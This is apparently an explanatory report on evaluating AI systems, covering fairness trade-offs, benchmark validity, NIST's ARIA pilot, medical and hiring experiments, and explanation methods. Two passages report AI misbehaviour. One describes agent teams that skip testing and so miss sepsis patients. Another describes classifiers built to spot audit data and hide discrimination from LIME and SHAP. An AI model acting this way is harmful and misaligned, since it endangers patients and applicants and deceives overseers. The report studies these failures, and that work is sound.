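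The legal standing of the four-fifths rule in the US has just changed. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, has approved a final rule withdrawing the employee selection guidelines. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026) dates the 2–1 vote to 8 December and notes that employers can still be liable for practices with a disparate impact.

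The four-fifths rule has always been a rough test. Suppose software accepts 96% of one group and 80% of another. The ratio of 0.83 passes, but the software rejects 20% of the second group and 4% of the first, five times the rate. The ratio also doesn't depend on who is qualified, so an employer could pass by choosing at random. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

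### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

Chouldechova showed that an imperfect program cannot have both equal precision and equal error rates when the groups have different base rates. The derivation takes only a few steps. Call the base rate p, the precision PPV (for positive predictive value), the false-negative rate FNR and the false-positive rate FPR. Then, in a group of N people:

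1. The number of real cases is pN, and the program flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them.
2. If a share PPV of all flags are right, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for each correct one. The number of false positives is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The number of people who are not real cases is (1 − p)N. Dividing the false positives by this number gives the false-positive rate.

The result is:

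FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and false-negative rate, only p can differ on the right side of the equation, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false-positive rate. The calculation below uses two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 30% and 15%. Both groups have a precision of 0.6 and a false-negative rate of 0.4.

| | Group A | Group B |
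|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 300 | 150 |
| Real cases flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Real cases missed | 120 | 60 |
| False positives | 120 | 60 |
| People who are not real cases | 700 | 850 |
| False-positive rate | 17.1% | 7.1% |

Innocent people in group A are flagged more than twice as often as innocent people in group B, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

Correcting one measure makes another worse. To bring group A's false-positive rate down to 7.1% while keeping precision at 0.6, the program would have to miss 75% of group A's real cases instead of 40%. If both groups instead had a false-positive rate of 17.1% and a false-negative rate of 40%, precision in group B would fall to 38%, so a flag would be much less likely to be correct for someone in group B than for someone in group A.

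The conflict first attracted attention through COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the software wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the software's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. An earlier version of the same paper, Chouldechova (2016), gives false-positive rates of 45% for black and 23% for white defendants, and false-negative rates of 28% and 48%. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% and 39%. These figures imply a precision of about 62% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so they are broadly consistent with both claims.

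Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores. They required scores to be calibrated within each group, and required the average score to be equal across groups both for people who have the predicted outcome and for people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

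Suppose the average score is x for real cases and y for everyone else, in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p. Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same too, unless x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

The proof holds however the scores are produced. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, it applies equally to human decision-makers, so replacing the software with a judge or a nurse would not remove the conflict.

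### Settling for nearly equal

In practice, few people need the measures to be exactly equal. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed gaps of up to five percentage points in precision and in both error rates. They tested 32 combinations of a prediction task and a personal attribute, such as sex or race, from five real datasets, including Ukrainian exam results and Taiwanese loans. In 29 of the 32, they found a list of people to select that kept all three gaps within this limit without any loss of precision, for at least some list lengths.

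Such lists were easier to find when the groups' base rates were close together and near 50%. One of the three failures was a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. A US task on travel times had a slightly larger gap between racial groups, but its base rates were between 49% and 69%, and lists of up to 55% of the sample worked.

If the program improves, the made-up groups A and B can also come within five points of each other on precision, missed cases and false positives. Suppose its precision rises to 70% in group A and 65% in group B, while it misses 45% of real cases in A and 40% in B. The false-positive rates are then 10.1% and 5.7%, so the program still flags innocent people in group A almost twice as often as those in group B. When rates are low, a margin in percentage points can allow a large difference in people's chances, so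 an assessor should check the ratio too.

Bell and colleagues also chose their lists knowing how each person had turned out. Their experiment shows that fair selections usually exist, but not how a deployer, who has to choose before the outcomes are known, can find one. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) offer one method, which adjusts an existing model's outputs to bring selection rates, error rates and precision close to equality at the same time. They report little loss of performance.

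Better prediction helps as well. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, studied scores that are accurate as probabilities for the population as a whole. They showed that miscalibration within groups and imbalance between groups add up, with suitable weights, to a fixed total:

total unfairness = mean squared error × difference in group share

The *mean squared error* is the average squared difference between the score and the actual outcome, which is recorded as 1 or 0. The difference in group share is one group's share of the real cases minus its share of everyone else. If the groups and outcomes stay the same, halving the mean squared error halves the total. Elzayn and Goldin tried standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and the total grew because the predictions became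 less accurate.

This is a good argument against assuming that fairness always reduces accuracy. But the total is a net figure, so unfairness in one direction can cancel unfairness in the other. Elzayn and Goldin say explicitly that their equation cannot show which distribution is ethically right.

### Who bears which error

Another reply is that most decisions do not need every measure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives three examples. For a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false-negative rates may matter most, because a missed patient gets no second look. In detention decisions, a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended, so there is a strong case for equal false-positive rates. When a doctor compares a risk score with a single threshold, calibration makes the score usable.

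Chouldechova's work shows how to convert a gap in error rates into a measure of harm. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence and a low-risk rating adds nothing, the gap in average added time between black and white defendants who would not have reoffended is 12 months multiplied by the gap in their false-positive rates. With the COMPAS rates of 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants, these black defendants would serve 2.6 months more on average. If a high-risk rating led to a place on a job-training scheme instead, the same errors would benefit more of these black defendants, and people would worry more about defendants who would reoffend but were rated low-risk.

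The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes another measure, which the philosophers Babic and Johnson King proposed with the same concern in mind. They compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, and treat a difference as initial evidence that the decision-maker cares less about one group. The program makes 120 errors of each kind in group A and 60 of each kind in group B, so the ratio is 1 in both groups and they do equally well by this measure. Someone who looked only at false-positive rates would conclude that the program was unfair to group A.

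These replies work well for many decisions. A school that offers tutoring to a small share of its pupils can often get close to equality on several measures, and if it can't, it has good reason to give priority to errors that miss pupils who need help. The replies help least when base rates differ widely between groups and both kinds of error are grave. In child protection, a false positive can lead to an investigation of an innocent family, and a false negative can leave a child in danger. When the agency chooses a measure, it decides which harm to spread evenly, and the families affected may reasonably disagree with its choice.

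In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) argues that the dilemma arises partly because analysts study a single decision in isolation. He proposes that they also examine the social conditions behind the different base rates and the decision's effects on people. For example, a court that sent reminders and paid for transport might reduce missed hearings and then have less need to predict who will miss one. This is often the better solution, but hospitals and courts usually have to make decisions before those conditions change.

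### Deleting the protected attribute

Builders sometimes try to avoid the problem by removing race or gender from the data. COMPAS did not use race, but its error rates still differed by race because other information can stand in for the missing attribute. Suppose a lender approves every farmer who holds a land title, and 80% of men but only 40% of women hold one. The rule does not use gender, but the selection-rate ratio is 40%/80% = 0.5.

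Removing every trace of the attribute is not a promising solution either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that when base rates differ between groups, removing group information from the data, both overall and within each outcome class, also removes all the predictive signal. The model would then be fair, but its predictions would be no better than chance.

Removing gender from a model's inputs can introduce a disparity. If women with a given criminal record reoffend less often than men with the same record, a score that ignores gender will overstate the women's risk. Chouldechova mentions early findings on a risk tool for US federal courts, which suggested that its scores were well calibrated by race but not by gender.

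It also makes a disparity harder to see, because the lender could not calculate the ratio of 0.5 without a record of gender. A builder can keep gender out of the model's inputs and store it separately for testing, but this carries the same privacy risk as in GIZ's coffee project.

The same disagreement extends to employers' records. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the commission also voted on 8 December to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that companies have misused the figures to favour some groups and that investigators can still subpoena them. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against, said, "Erasing data won't erase discrimination." Lucas is concerned about people using the data to make decisions, which separate storage is meant to prevent.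 But investigators have used the reports to decide where to look, and a subpoena is less useful for deciding this because it comes after an investigation has begun.

### What the numbers are supposed to measure

The calculations so far assume that the records correctly identify real cases, but often they don't. A *proxy target* is the measurable outcome that a model predicts in place of what its users care about. Courts care about reoffending, but many offences never come to light, so in COMPAS, reoffending means a new arrest within two years.

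Suppose 30% of people in each of two groups reoffend. The police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 40% in the other, and never arrest anyone by mistake. The recorded reoffending rates are then 24% and 12%. A model that predicted these arrests perfectly would have 100% accuracy, with equal precision and error rates for both groups. It would also miss 20% of the actual reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. No fairness measure based on the arrest records could reveal this, because the records omit the same reoffenders.

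Accuracy scores leave out what social scientists call *construct validity*, the extent to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought the idea to the study of algorithms in *Measurement and Fairness*. A *construct* is something nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's quality or the risk that a person will reoffend. To measure it, people have to choose observable signs and make assumptions about how they relate to it. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in the literature on algorithmic fairness come from a mismatch between the construct and its measurement.

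Some mismatches are easy to miss even when the quantity looks simple. The UK's Universal Credit system measured a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages paid into an account during a one-month period. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result, even though every payment was recorded correctly. Jacobs and Wallach also describe US school districts that use changes in pupils' test scores to measure teachers' effectiveness. A model could predict test scores very well and still be a poor measure of how effective teachers are.

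A proxy is often unavoidable, so an assessor needs ways to test it. The assessor can ask what the proxy leaves out, such as everything a good teacher does that an exam does not cover, or compare it with a different measure of the same thing, such as classroom observations. The assessor can also ask whether the errors are likely to be larger for some groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a case where a second measure mattered. After Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to make the base rates equal, the usual fairness measures indicated parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

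In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue against treating a few influential benchmarks as measures of general ability. Any benchmark covers a limited range of tasks that particular people chose for particular reasons. A high score is evidence about those tasks, but a claim about "language understanding" or "vision" in general needs further evidence. They recommend that researchers keep using benchmarks, but for narrower claims and alongside other methods of evaluation.

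Models that do better on general benchmarks often do better at many other things too, so benchmarks are reasonable for drawing up a shortlist, but they don't replace testing the application itself. Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, have the same problem. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) says that construct validity still gets little attention in AI evaluation, and cites evidence that tests of agents fail to support the productivity claims people base on them.

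### What mathematics cannot settle

Jacobs and Wallach point out that fairness is a construct that people understand in conflicting ways. Two analysts who agree on every number may still disagree about whether to require equal precision or equal error rates, because they differ on what people are owed. Jacobs and Wallach want such disagreements stated openly as disagreements about values, because the people an application affects are less able to take part when the argument is in equations. Chouldechova likewise calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

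Mathematics can still show that no system can satisfy every measure at once, and how many people would bear each kind of error under each option. But it cannot determine how many false accusations are worth one prevented crime.

It also cannot determine whether anyone should build the system. A court could make its false-positive rates equal by wrongly detaining more people from the group with the lower rate. Someone may also object to the state detaining people for crimes they have not committed, however evenly it spreads the mistakes. A defender could reply that judges already make such predictions, and Chouldechova cites research suggesting that statistical tools tend to be more accurate than professional judgement. That is a reason to prefer the tool if the court will detain people on a prediction anyway. Whether it should do so depends on the limits of the state's power, and the answer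 would be the same if a judge made the predictions without a tool.

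## Experiments comparing model tests with real use

Builders usually choose a model partly by its test scores, so it matters whether those scores predict how an application will behave once people use it. An experiment can check this by testing the same model twice, first with fixed questions and then in conditions closer to real use. In the experiments so far, test scores have been poor predictors, sometimes making an application look riskier than it was in use but more often making it look safer. Most of these experiments have used small samples or models that are now old.

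### One application, three kinds of test

In November 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), which reports the results of a pilot called ARIA 0.1. Five organisations submitted seven chatbots for three everyday tasks, each of which stood in for a more serious risk. The TV chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. The meal planner had to respect people's diets, a stand-in for problems with personalisation, such as harmful bias. The travel planner had to avoid stating falsehoods with confidence.

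NIST tested the applications in three ways:

- *Model testing* used a short script of fixed prompts, with three for TV, eight for meals and five for travel. The meal prompts were all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations such as a vegetarian guest, a $50 budget and a nut allergy.
- In *red teaming*, people tried to make the application break its rules, for example by getting it to put an allergen in a recipe or give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.
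- In *field testing*, people planned a meal or a trip of their own, chatted until they had what they needed, and filled in a questionnaire.

Seven annotators then labelled 508 dialogues. Among other things, they recorded whether the information was out of date and whether the application had violated a *guardrail*, a rule about what it may and may not tell the user. Withholding permitted information also counted as a violation.

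NIST combined the annotators' labels and the users' ratings in what it calls the Contextual Robustness Index. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain the calculation:

1. Convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier.
2. Average the answers to each question, then average across questions, to get one score from the annotators and one from the users. For users' ratings in field tests, take the median instead.
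3. Average the annotators' and users' scores to get a score for each kind of test. Model testing has only an annotators' score, because an engineer ran the script.
4. Take the highest of the three test scores as the overall score.

In the meal planner's field test, for example, the annotators' score was 3.56 and the users' score was 2.03, which average to 2.80. Taking the highest test score at the end means that a good result on one test cannot hide a bad result on another. It also means that the least reliable test can determine the overall score. NIST (2025) gives these example scores for three of the applications:

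| | Travel planner | TV chatbot | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The meal planner looked riskier with the fixed prompts than in the field test, while the other two applications looked safer. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the meal planner's result. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may respond poorly to scripted prompts, or the script may not resemble how people plan meals.

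The detailed scores are evidence against the first explanation, because the gap remains without the users' ratings. On the five questions that annotators answered in both model testing and field testing, the meal planner averages 6.30 in model testing and 2.84 in field testing. The script is a more likely cause. One of its eight prompts asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", which few people planning a barbecue would type.

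The same check weakens the TV result. On the five shared questions, the TV chatbot averages 2.29 in model testing and 2.88 in field testing, so most of the reported two-point gap comes from questions that were not part of model testing, including the users' ratings. The gap also depends on the choice of average. The users' scores on five questions were 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0, which have a median of 5.00 but a mean of 3.33. With the mean, the field-test score would be about 3.46 instead of 4.29. The ratings are still informative because users found the chatbot only middling for helpfulness and completeness, which the scripted tests could not measure. The 0 was for spoilers, and it is only weak reassurance because someone who hasn't seen a series may not recognise a spoiler.

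These scores come from a small pilot with 19 field testers and 51 red teamers and have no margins of error. NIST warns that comparisons between the applications are not meaningful, because each does a different task. The meal planner's 6.30 therefore doesn't show that it is worse than the TV chatbot.

The annotators also found many dialogues hard to judge. Of 964 labels on whether a guardrail had failed, 185 were "yes", 445 were "no" and 111 were "unable to determine". The other 223 had no verdict because of the annotator's answer to an earlier question. Of the "yes" and "no" labels, 29% recorded a violation, compared with 18% in a smaller set that NIST describes as calibrated. An estimate of how often an application breaks its rules can depend heavily on how people label the dialogues.

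In September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. The main change from the pilot report, which described what NIST itself had done, is that other organisations now have a guide to planning an evaluation. Planning ahead could fix one weakness of the pilot, which was that NIST decided only after the testing which questions would count towards the index. A separate NIST draft from August, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals.

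### Medical advice from a chatbot

A much larger experiment tested whether language models help the public make medical decisions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten written scenarios. In one, a student gets a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to choose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions that led to their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

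The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group provided 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which one language model simulated the patient and consulted another.

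| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The choice of action probably matters more to a patient's health, and the models appear to have neither helped nor measurably harmed that choice.

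In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% when they were tested alone. One reason is that users left out information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added further symptoms later in only seven of those. The drop was even larger between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users were not much better than chance at picking out the right ones, and about 39% of the conditions in their final answers were correct.

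The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other received the correct advice to get emergency care.

The models' exam scores did not predict how well people did when using them. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, which they chose to match the medical conditions in the scenarios. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

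Simulated patients were a poor substitute for real people. When the simulated patients' accuracy on a scenario was ten percentage points higher, real people's accuracy in choosing an action was only about two or three points higher. The two groups' accuracy in naming conditions was unrelated. The simulated patients' choices also varied much less than real people's. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right action either every time or never.

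The comparison makes the models look better than they should, because a doctor's complete description of a case is more than any patient would provide. Exam questions give models the same advantage, which is one reason exam scores are misleading. A more serious limitation is that the participants only imagined being ill. Someone with a real headache might describe it better, or might panic and describe it worse.

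The models are also old, since the experiment ran from August to October 2024. A newer model might ask better follow-up questions and recover some of the missing information, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users. Their percentages shouldn't be taken as the performance of a chatbot in late 2026, but a builder who wants to claim that a newer chatbot helps patients would need to repeat the experiment with it.

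### Hiring tests with realistic details

Fairness tests can also be falsely reassuring. In a common test of hiring software, testers give a model the same résumé under names that suggest different races or genders, and compare how often it recommends an interview. Earlier studies found that simply instructing the model not to discriminate could remove the gap between groups.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) repeated the simple test in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* and got the same reassuring result. They then kept the instruction not to discriminate but added details that an employer's prompt might well include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

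Karvonen and Marks found gaps in all seven models they tested. When the prompt included details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap between black and white candidates rose from 2 percentage points to 11, in favour of black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps always favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gaps, but gaps of a similar size remained after they removed it.

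Small changes to the prompt had large effects. The gap disappeared when the prompt required the three commercial models to reason step by step before answering. It returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates, although that test used an older Claude model instead of Claude 4 Sonnet. An examiner who tried only one of these prompts could have judged the models fair or unfair, depending on the prompt.

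Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found no mention of either in its reasoning. Removing names was not enough to prevent the bias, because some models favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni group from a historically black college, which stood in for race as the land title did for gender in the lender's rule.

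An 11-point gap is more serious at an employer that interviews few applicants. If a model recommends 60% of one group and 49% of another, the selection-rate ratio is 0.82. If it recommends 20% and 9%, the ratio is 0.45.

Karvonen and Marks also tried to reduce the gaps in the four open models by adjusting each model's internal signals for race and gender towards a neutral value. The gaps fell to less than 2.5 points in every case, while scores on a general knowledge benchmark fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method is promising, but it requires access to the model's internal workings, which many builders lack because they rent a model over the internet.

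Their tests were more realistic than the simple ones but still differed considerably from real hiring. The prompts usually had no detailed job description, the résumés all came from information technology, and the tests compared only black candidates with white candidates and men with women. They also cite a large study that included job descriptions and locations and found gaps of only 1% to 2%, so adding context doesn't always produce a large gap.

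The direction of bias can also change with the task. In Born and colleagues' 2026 experiments on salary negotiation, language models recommended lower targets to women. A company that finds its shortlisting software slightly favours women therefore can't assume that a careers chatbot built on the same model does too.

### Adding a search step or more agents

Many applications add components that a test of the model alone does not cover. One of the most common is *retrieval*, in which the application looks up documents before the model answers, as the farm-advice services do. Retrieval can supply current or local information, but it can also return the wrong document.

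The medical experiment provides a little evidence on the effect of retrieval, because Command R+ searched the internet before answering. It mentioned a relevant condition in 73% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4o and 67% for Llama 3. But its users named slightly fewer relevant conditions in their final answers than users of the other two. These differences are small, and the three models differ in many other ways, so the results don't show whether retrieval helped. A builder could test this more directly by having people use the same application with its document library switched on and with it switched off.

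The evidence about teams of AI agents is stronger. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine, made up of one manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same model.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. The test data had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even with no false alarms, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445, so the agents had to choose which goal to give up.

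The second job was to write a program that recommends news articles, with similarly incompatible goals for limiting misinformation and attracting views. The table shows how many percentage points worse the teams did than a single agent on the safety goal. For sepsis this is the drop in the detection rate, and for news it is the rise in misinformation's share of recommended articles.

| Anthropic model | Sepsis | News |
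|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

A drop of 59 points means missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one job and the smallest on the other. So a builder could not have predicted the team's behaviour from a test of one agent, or from the same team's results on a different job.

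Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer agent worked on its own part, and teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but they explained the news results less well. One weakness in the evidence is that another Claude model labelled the transcripts and knew how each run had turned out, although it had to support each label with a quotation.

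Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. On the sepsis job, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent.

The safety score rewards caution, so these results need careful interpretation. A program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis and get a perfect safety score, at $4,000 per patient. The teams may partly have made a different choice between lives and money, and the experiment uses the single agent's choice as its standard without showing that it was right. All five models came from Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. Even so, a hospital would want to know that reorganising the agents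 could make the same model, with the same instructions, miss many more patients.

### What benchmarks are still good for

The main defence of benchmarks is that they are cheap, test every model on the same questions, and can be run overnight after every update. Studies with people take much longer. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published the results in February 2026, by which time newer models were available. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, call benchmark testing "invaluable during model development", even though they designed ARIA because accuracy scores give too little information about effects on people.

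Benchmarks are most useful for catching *regressions*, which are updates that break something that used to work. The builder compares an application with its own earlier version, so the score doesn't have to predict how many people will be harmed, and a sudden drop is a reason to investigate. But the test has to run the whole application with its real prompt. If an employer added "only accept the top 10%" to its prompt, the change could introduce a racial gap, and a test that used a simpler prompt would miss it because the score would stay the same.

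Benchmarks also help ensure that known errors stay fixed. When a farm chatbot's speech software confuses "mushroom" with a word for mosquitoes, the builder can add recordings of farmers saying "mushroom" to the test set and run them after each update. Field tests complement benchmarks by finding errors that nobody thought to include, which benchmarks can then check for with little effort.

Benchmarks are still reasonable for shortlisting models. But the meal planner did badly on its scripted test and much better with people, so a builder should read the failed answers before rejecting a model.

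NIST is trying to make benchmark scores more reliable. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes a service that grades models on exclusive data, which should make it less likely that a model scores well because the questions were in its training data. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* covers NIST's advice on benchmark statistics. Both should help builders compare models, but a benchmark with secret questions and sound statistics would still not test how a model responds when a patient forgets to mention a symptom.

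The evidence rules out using a benchmark score to estimate how often an application will harm people, or to justify not testing it with them. Cost is also a weaker reason to skip such tests than it seems. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total for the 1,298 people in the results, though staff and software would have added to that. A builder can also start much smaller, for example by watching 50 farmers phone the bean service and asking each what they would do next.

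Such a small test would find common problems but could easily miss rare ones. If none of the 50 calls led to dangerous advice, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%. Automated tests can help find the rare problems because a builder can run thousands of them, but only if someone has thought of the right questions to ask.

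## Experiments on whether explanations help

Tests with real users can show how often an application goes wrong, but not why it gave a particular answer. Assessors therefore often ask whether the application explains its outputs. A builder can easily answer yes, because free software can attach a chart of reasons to almost any model. Experiments have tested whether such explanations accurately reflect how the model works and whether they help people make better decisions. The results have been fairly disappointing on both counts, although explanations have some good uses.

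### Who needs the explanation

Suppose a lender's program turns down a farmer's loan application. An auditor checking the program needs to know what drove the score, including anything the lender would rather hide. The loan officer, who can overrule the program, needs help telling its good recommendations from its bad ones. The farmer needs to know which facts counted against her, so that she can correct a mistake or reapply with a better chance.

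Each of these uses needs its own test. The auditor can compare the explanation with the model's behaviour. Researchers can count how many correct decisions loan officers make with and without explanations. They can also test whether people like the farmer can find an error and get it corrected.

### From a scorecard to LIME and SHAP

An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation. The lender could use a scorecard that starts everyone at 70 points, subtracts 18 for a low income and 16 for a missed payment, and approves anyone with at least 50. The farmer has a low income and a missed payment, so she scores 36. The calculation is the explanation, so the explanation always matches how the model works, though the lender may have chosen the wrong points.

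Many models are too complicated to follow in this way. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Two of the best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, give each *feature*, such as income, a number for its contribution to a single prediction.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) imitates the complicated model with a simple one that only has to work for cases like the farmer's. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) describes the procedure, which for the loan would run as follows:

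1. Make up many applicants, drawing their incomes, debts and so on at random from a distribution based on the real data.
2. Get the lender's model to score all of them.
3. Give more weight to the made-up applicants who most resemble the farmer.
4. Fit a simple linear formula to the weighted scores.
5. Use the formula's coefficients as the contributions of the features.

LIME's formula only approximates the original model. In a loan example in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), the model calculated a customer's probability of default as 1, and the formula calculated it as 0.99. The formula may approximate the model poorly for other customers. The same survey warns that LIME may be unsuitable where the law requires a complete explanation.

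*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP takes the difference between an applicant's score and a reference score, often the average, and divides it among the features. The method of division comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with an opaque model whose average score across applicants is 60. The expected score is 50 if we know only that the farmer has a low income, 54 if we know only that she missed a payment, and 36 if we know both. Each fact's contribution depends on which one comes first, so SHAP averages that contribution over the possible orders.

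| | Low income | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | −10 | −14 |
| Missed payment first | −18 | −6 |
| Average | −14 | −10 |

The contributions add up to the farmer's score: 60 − 14 − 10 = 36. With 20 features there would be more than a million combinations, so software usually approximates the contributions. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the general-purpose approximations assume the features are independent. They rarely are in lending, where, for example, people with higher incomes tend to own more land.

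Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing up the score has a certain set of desirable properties. But the result depends on the choice of reference. If the lender instead compares the farmer with someone who has the same low income, no missed payment and a score of 55, income contributes nothing and the missed payment contributes −19. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes several versions of the method that can apply to the same decision.

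Both sets of numbers are correct, but the second is more useful to the farmer because it shows that she would have got the loan if she hadn't missed the payment, whereas the first lists income first. An explanation of what would have changed the result is called a *counterfactual explanation*.

### Whether the explanation matches the model

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what drove the output. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest builder could produce unfaithful ones. LIME and SHAP explain a model by testing it on artificial records, many of which don't resemble any real person. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated against real people but relied on harmless features when they recognised an artificial record. The explanations therefore pointed to the harmless features.

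One of their tests used the COMPAS data on reoffending. Researchers have since worked on defences, including one in *SHLIME* (2025). A simpler check is to compare the program's decisions about real people in different groups, because discrimination against real applicants would affect those decisions even if the bias were hidden from LIME.

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same prediction, which is a problem even for honest builders. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna and colleagues, 2022), 84% of data scientists said they encountered such disagreements in their everyday work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) points out that practitioners then have little evidence about which explanation to trust, and proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. That would make explanations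 less confusing, but methods that agree can still be wrong.

### When a language model explains itself

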